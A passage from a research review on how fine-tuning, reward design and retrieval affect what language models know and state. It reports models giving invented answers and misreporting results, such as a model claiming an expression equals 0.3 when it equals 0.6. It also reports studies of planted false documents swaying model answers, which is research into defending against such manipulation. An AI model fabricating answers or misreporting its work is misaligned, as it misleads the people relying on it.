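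The group also studied what fine-tuning makes a model forget. The dblp page *Hongyu Lin* lists a 2024 conference paper by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, whose title gives two possible explanations for a lower score after fine-tuning. The model may have moved away from the style of text in which it used to express a fact, or it may have lost the fact. In the first case, more training on ordinary text should restore the score. A comparison of answers before and after fine-tuning, such as Ren's, can't show which explanation is correct.

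Tang, Yu and colleagues, including Lin, examined model weights in a 2026 study. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Hongyu Lin*, they could substantially alter the weight changes made by post-training, including many of their signs, while the model kept its performance. What post-training adds evidently doesn't depend on the exact values of those changes, but this doesn't show whether it adds style or knowledge.

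### Unknown facts without answer options

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran a more careful test at Google on one model, PaLM 2-S. Their questions had no listed options, so the model could not learn to avoid an option it favoured. They also tested the model's existing knowledge more thoroughly, using ten different sets of solved examples and 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it, and sorted known facts into three grades by how reliably the model produced them.

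The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the training set, the unknown examples did real damage. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u

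Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. The actual scores for this mixture fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8%.

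Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on facts it had known well. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, accuracy on its most reliable facts was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point. The damage extended to other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. The paper's interpretation is that the model learns to produce answers it has no basis for. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy but left many questions unanswered.

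Gekhman and colleagues say that Ren's findings agree with theirs, and they do on the main point, but the timing differs. Ren's models got much worse after three passes, while unknown facts were still harmless to PaLM 2-S after five or more. The models and training settings also differed, but the gap in timing makes it more likely that the multiple-choice format caused part of Ren's result.

Both studies also found that training only on facts a model already knows reliably doesn't give the best results. Training PaLM 2-S only on facts it always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts it sometimes got right. Gekhman and colleagues infer that fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affects how well a model can use what it learned in pretraining.

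Later work has investigated how new facts do harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that someone lives in Oslo might start answering "Oslo" to other questions. This effect is more specific than a general tendency to guess, and the two could occur together.

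### Getting facts into the weights

Further training can still add facts to a model. In *Memorizing is Not Enough* (2025), Xu, Ji and colleagues, including Lin, added facts to LLaMA 3-8B by continuing its pretraining. They avoided instruction fine-tuning because of the risk Gekhman's group had described. They invented facts about places such as "FrankTown", presented each one 20 times, and tested four levels of learning: completing the original sentence, answering a reworded question, reasoning over several new facts, and combining new facts with old ones.

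Repeating the same sentence brought the first level to about 95% but left the second at about 20%. Rewriting the sentence in varied styles raised the second to around 64%. For reasoning, the training data also had to contain worked examples that used the facts in a single step. With sample reasoning in the prompt, the model scored 3.7 on three-step questions about new entities after plain repetition and 49.3 after training with worked examples. The original model scored 55.3 on comparable questions about facts it already knew. A score as low as 3.7 suggests that repetition also damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer.

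The later study by Xu and colleagues suggests that Ren's result partly reflects limited exposure to each fact. Ren's models saw each fact in only one wording over three training passes, which is too little variety, by the later study's standards, to make a fact usable.

Outside researchers disagree about how useful memorisation is. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model first memorises pairs of names, with a meaningless token in place of the relation between them. After further training on a small subset of the pairs with a real question, it could answer real questions about the other pairs. Training with even one well-chosen phrasing could be enough. Rote learning may therefore store a fact in a form that a little extra training can make accessible.

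The less favourable results come from tests that demand more than recall. *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, reports that fine-tuning on question-answer pairs does poorly at building knowledge coherent enough for complex reasoning. *Enhancing Knowledge Injection with Surrounding Backgrounds in Continual Training LLMs*, from 2026, used six tasks, from direct recall to simulated scenarios, and found that fine-tuning on simple rewrites of a fact mostly taught the model which words occur together. Xu's results for paraphrases were more favourable, though they also helped far less with reasoning than with recall.

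The newest benchmarks separate cases that earlier work did not distinguish. Li and Goyal, in *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), simulate realistic changes in the world and test both whether a model remembers an update and whether it can reason from it. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) has one benchmark for facts a model lacks and another for facts that contradict its beliefs. The second also tests whether the old belief returns. Ren's incompatible set contains facts of the contradictory kind, because the model had confidently chosen another answer. Gekhman's unknown facts are a mixture of both kinds, since a model that never gives the right answer may have a firm wrong belief or none at all. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning can teach facts.

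### Whether training what a model says changes what it chooses

Alignment training is also meant to instil values, and a model may likewise learn to state a value without being able to apply it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,225 pairs of questions in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. The "word" question asks the model to choose between two opinions, for example on whether all children should have to finish school before starting work. The "deed" question puts the model in a situation, such as that of a career counsellor whose student is struggling at school, and offers two actions, one matching each opinion. Random answers would match in half the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched in 76% of pairs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's in 73% and Llama-2-7B-Chat's in 49%.

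Xu and colleagues then trained small open models to reverse their original choices on only one type of question. The effect on the other type was weak and unpredictable. Neither asking the models to reason about their beliefs first nor adding paraphrases and new situations to the training data fixed this. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's statements and its choices draw on separate stores of knowledge. The results are also consistent with a single store that the training barely changed.

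Their claim that alignment makes the inconsistency worse is less well supported. They compared five pretrained models with their aligned versions, and in three of the five pairs the aligned version's actions matched its stated opinions more often. The claim rests on a second measure, which compares the probabilities of the two options. A model that gives both options similar probabilities scores well on this measure almost automatically. If it favors one option 55 to 45 when asked for an opinion and the other 55 to 45 when asked to act, it scores 0.99 out of 1 despite contradicting itself.

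A separate study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), also found substantial gaps between the values models state and the actions they choose, using 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. It warns against predicting behaviour from stated values. In Xu's study, though, a "deed" is an answer to a multiple-choice question, and a model working as an agent might behave differently.

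## Answering within the limits of a model's knowledge and of retrieved text

If fine-tuning adds few facts to a model, users will keep asking it things it doesn't know. The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can answer correctly from its parameter knowledge and what it can't. Suppose a user asks for the birth years of 100 composers and the model knows 60 of them. Each question can end in one of four ways:

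| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the year | Correct answer | Needless refusal |
| Model doesn't know the year | Invented answer | Honest refusal |

Rewarding a model only for correct answers leads it to make up answers. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that declines the 40 unknown questions scores 60. A model that guesses at them and is right one time in ten scores 64, with 36 invented dates, so training favours guessing. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the model that guesses drops to 28, while the model that declines still scores 60. When a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

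### Checking an answer fact by fact

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single reward for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are false. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), which rewards each statement separately.

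The policy model writes an answer and splits it into sentences, then into atomic facts, such as the year a magazine first appeared. For each fact, it reads passages retrieved from Wikipedia and picks one of five verdicts: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how much the fact helps answer the question. A program then finds the words that express the fact and attaches the reward to their last token. PPO can therefore penalise a wrong date without penalising the true statements around it.

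In the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, a correct fact scores 0.45, a vague one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7, each multiplied by a weight for importance. These scores alone would favor saying very little, so each sentence also gets an informativeness reward of 1.2·log(1 + G), where G is the sum of the importance weights in the sentence.

A fact that directly answers the question has a weight of 1.25. If it stands alone in a sentence, its truth reward is 0.56 if it is right and −2.13 if it is wrong. The informativeness reward adds 0.97 either way (with natural logarithms), for totals of 1.54 and −1.15. Stating the fact therefore raises the expected reward if the model has at least a 43% chance of being right. For a less important fact added to the same sentence, with a weight of 0.75, the threshold is 58%, because the informativeness reward grows more slowly as facts are added. The reward is thus more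 lenient towards a guess at the main answer than towards invented detail. The stricter settings for Llama3.1-8B raise the first threshold to about 59%.

Wen and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which often require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge what share of the facts in the answers were correct. The average share across HotpotQA, a second set of questions and a set of biographies rose from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen and from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama.

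Llama lost far fewer useful answers than Qwen. On biographies, Qwen's response rate fell from 73% to 59%, and its average number of correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5, while wrong facts fell from 23.1 to 15.5. Llama's response rate on biographies fell from 84% to 79%, with almost no loss of correct facts. On HotpotQA, Llama's correct facts rose from 4.6 to 6.2, and its wrong facts fell slightly.

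The main score doesn't reflect such drawbacks because it ignores length. A rival method, supervised fine-tuning for factual accuracy, scored 0.541 on biographies with only 5.7 correct facts per answer, while Llama without additional training scored 0.487 with 17.6 correct facts. Many users would prefer the longer answer, at least if they could check it.

RLFH also doesn't measure the knowledge boundary directly. If the model states a fact it knows but the retrieved passages don't mention, the likely verdict is "vague", and the model loses points. Training therefore favours claims that can be confirmed in Wikipedia. Wen and colleagues also warn that a model acting as its own judge could approve its own errors. The Wikipedia passages reduce this risk, though the model still has to read them correctly.

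### Learning to give up

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied puzzles, where a model fails because it lacks ability rather than facts. In their main puzzle, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, almost never gave up unless the prompt encouraged them to, and gpt-oss-120b didn't give up even then. Most failures looked like real solutions. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 gave an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equals 0.3.

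Guan and colleagues counted a puzzle as solvable for a model if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts. By this standard, 20% of Qwen3-32B's responses were answers to puzzles beyond its ability, and only 3.4% were refusals of puzzles it could solve.

Their training method, CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning), gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This reward has little effect if the model never refuses, because there are then no refusals to score above wrong answers. CaRL therefore turns each failed attempt into a refusal by cutting the final answer, inserting a sentence that admits failure, and having the model summarise how far it got. The edited attempt is added to the training data with a reward of 0.

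GRPO, the algorithm that updates the model, compares each response's reward with the average for the same puzzle. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is −1 and the model learns nothing. Adding 16 refusals, each with a reward of 0, raises the average to −0.5, so refusals are above average and failures below it. If 12 attempts succeed and 4 fail, the average with 4 added refusals is 0.4, so training discourages refusal. Training therefore encourages refusal when fewer than half the attempts succeed and discourages it when more than half do, the same 50% threshold as in the composer example.

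The table shows all responses before and after training on Countdown, in per cent. Neither model had trained on Sudoku.

| Model and puzzle | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown, before | 59.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown, after | 61.0 | 37.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown, before | 63.3 | 7.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown, after | 67.3 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku, before | 46.9 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
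| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku, after | 46.3 | 36.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku, before | 50.8 | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku, after | 44.9 | 38.9 | 16.3 |

On Countdown, honesty did not reduce the number of correct answers. On Sudoku, the larger model's accuracy fell by about six points, while its rate of wrong answers fell by about 14 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a developer could adjust the penalty to match.

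The added refusals matter more than the reward. Without them, Qwen3-8B still gave a wrong answer in 99% of the cases where it failed to find the right one, compared with 23% for the 14B model. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions and refusals worked well on Countdown, but both fine-tuned models declined more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

It is less clear that CaRL would work for factual questions, and Guan and colleagues leave these to later work. A model can check its arithmetic to see whether it has hit the target, but it can't check a composer's birth year this way. One encouraging result comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that do require knowledge, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.3% after training. The paper's reliability score, which counts a refusal as half a correct answer, implies that the model declined about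 19% of the questions, most of which it would have got wrong.

### Four tests of retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents fetched for the question, so it can answer beyond its own knowledge. The model must then judge what the documents support. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built four tests of this in English and Chinese. Most of the questions came from the latest news, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and each came with five documents. The English results were:

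| Test | What the model has to do | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Find the answer among related documents that lack it | ChatGPT: 96% with no noise, 76% when four of the five documents lacked the answer |
| Declining | Report that no document holds the answer | ChatGPT, the best model, declined 45% of the time |
| Combining | Join facts from several documents | Vicuna-7B, the best model: 60%, or 43% with two documents in five irrelevant |
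| False documents | Notice an error the researchers planted | ChatGPT: 89% with no documents, 9% with false ones |

The other models were ChatGLM-6B, ChatGLM2-6B, Qwen-7B-Chat and BELLE-7B, and "ChatGPT" was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many errors came from documents that were closely related to the question. ChatGLM2-6B gave the name of Apple's headset as "Apple Reality Pro", a name rumoured before the launch, although one document contained the real name, Vision Pro. When asked for the World Cup groups of France and Germany, it put both teams in France's group.

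The test with false documents used questions that the model could already answer correctly, and the prompt included a warning that documents might contain errors. ChatGPT still flagged an error in only about 8% of cases. The right behaviour is less obvious here than in the other tests, because if a document names a different prime minister from the one the model would give, the document may be false or the model may be out of date. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is normally based on the assumption that the document is more reliable than the model.

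These scores are too old to show how current models do, but later work finds the same kinds of failure in somewhat newer ones. Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues report in *The Mechanics of Interference* that models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families fail to prioritize correct documents over misleading ones on the same topic. Xiong, He and colleagues note in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* that models can still invent content that the retrieved text doesn't support. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

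### Labelling documents by credibility

One remedy is to tell the model how much to trust each document, which Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. Credibility labels alone did not reliably help. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on 2WikiMHQA, whose questions require several documents, fell from 31.2% to 17.6% when the prompt included the labels.

So Pan and colleagues trained models to use the labels. They took existing question-answering data, split the documents into passages and sentences, and had a retriever score how relevant each piece was to the question. They converted these scores into labels of high, medium or low. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to both the content and the labels. Fine-tuning on these explanations taught the smaller models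 to reason in the same way.

In the tests, a document's label could also depend on its age and source. Suppose high is 3 and low is 1. If a question concerns news that stays current for a month, a highly relevant article that is two and a half months old drops two levels, from 3 to 1. The final label is the lower of this number and the source's level.

The trained LLaMA-2-7B reached 57.8% on 2WikiMHQA. On questions about recent events, where most of the documents were irrelevant or outdated, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 82.6%. Pan and colleagues also tested multiple-choice news questions with three fake articles for every real one. Mistral-7B's accuracy on these rose from 20.4% to 61.3%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

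The fake-news result shows that the model follows labels, but it is little evidence of whether the model can recognise a fake. Pan and colleagues had generated the fake articles themselves, so they could label every one as unreliable. In practice, someone has to judge which texts are reliable, and mistakes can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the retriever's labels with perfect ones, the 7B model's accuracy on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. The retriever's errors were not deliberate. A false article from a highly rated source would probably do more harm to a model trained to trust the label than to an ordinary one.

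Later work tries to produce the labels automatically. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from how closely it agrees in meaning with the other documents. This works only if the documents are reasonably independent.

### Features that favour document or memory

Another approach is to look inside the model for what determines whether it answers from a retrieved document or from memory. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

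They identified features associated with whether the model relies on the supplied text or on memory, and with whether it answers or declines. They then ran intervention experiments, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This gives better evidence than a correlation, because a feature can be active during a decision without affecting it.

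If such features work reliably, a developer could make a model more willing to decline without retraining it. But being able to adjust how much a model trusts documents doesn't show when a document deserves trust. Making the model rely more on its memory would protect it from a planted falsehood but also make it ignore a genuine correction. Giannetti and colleagues use sparse autoencoders more narrowly, to correct the influence of misleading documents.

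### How one false statement spreads

A false document can also affect answers to questions it doesn't address. Bian, Lin and others studied this in a 2023 paper first titled *A Drop of Ink Makes a Million Think* and later renamed *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*. They wrote false statements such as "Water itself is highly toxic" and presented each as a tweet, a blog post, a news report or a research paper. Each statement had nine questions, which were direct (is water poisonous?), indirect (do people want to drink water when thirsty?) or peripheral (did life start in water?). Ten volunteers judged the answers against real-world facts.

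ChatGPT answered over 95% of the questions correctly without the false text. Adding the text reduced its accuracy to 32.9% on direct questions, 47.1% on indirect ones and 53.3% on peripheral ones. The false claim also affected conclusions several steps away from it, where a reader would be less likely to trace the error to its source.

Style also affected accuracy, which fell at each step from tweet to blog post to news report to research paper in all three models tested. With four styles, a single model would show this order by chance about 4% of the time, but all three are unlikely to. The models were apparently influenced by how authoritative the text looked, which is easy to fake.

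Bian and colleagues describe the effect as a change in the model's memory, but text in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. In a comparison on the Alpaca model, one false text in the prompt cut accuracy from 81.1% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning all the weights on 1,846 false texts cut it only to 67.5%, and training just a small set of added weights cut it to 56.9%. For this model, a single false retrieved text did more damage than fine-tuning on many, but the damage ends when the text is removed from the prompt.

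The paper also found that later GPT models, up to ChatGPT, were more easily swayed by an opinion in the prompt than earlier ones, possibly because training had made them follow the prompt more closely. When the prompt held texts supporting both sides, the models' answers returned to about where they had been with no text. A retrieval system that deliberately fetches opposing sources might therefore limit the effect, at least on matters of opinion.

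### Machine-written text in search results

Retrieval also depends on what the search engine finds, and language models now write some of the text it searches. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated what happens when models' answers are repeatedly added to that text. The title refers to a theory in communication studies that people keep quiet when they think their opinion is unpopular.

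The simulation began with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four datasets. Five language models answered every question from memory, and their answers were added to the collection. In each later round, a search system retrieved documents for each question, the models used them to write new answers, and a program removed phrases that would reveal a machine author before adding the answers to the collection.

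Most of the search methods favoured the machine-written text from the start. With five machine-written documents per question, these took between 20% and 88% of the top five places, depending on the method and the questions. Older keyword search favoured them least. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every dataset. (The group also reported a language bias in multilingual retrieval in 2026, so a document's language can matter as well as its content.)

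At first the new text improved the search results. On one dataset, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five keyword search results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. In later rounds this share declined, by an average of about a fifth on two of the datasets, yet the models' own accuracy stayed roughly level. This was because nearly all the top documents came to contain the correct answer for questions the models answered correctly, while nearly all the correct documents disappeared from the top results for questions they answered wrongly. The wrong answers therefore became permanent, and a user who searched further would find only documents that confirmed them.

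The simulation shows that this loop can occur, but it happens quickly partly because of the simulation's design. Five models each added one document per question per round, so after ten rounds there were about 50 machine-written answers to each exact question, enough to fill the top 50 results. Most text on the web doesn't answer one test question so precisely. People also keep publishing, and search engines can use links, clicks and spam filters. Chen and colleagues say that the outcome is not predetermined. Only measurements of live search results could show how far it has happened.

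Still, the loop points to a weakness in judging credibility by agreement, as *CrEst* does. Documents derived from the same wrong answer will agree with one another, so a remaining human-written page with the right answer will look like the outlier.
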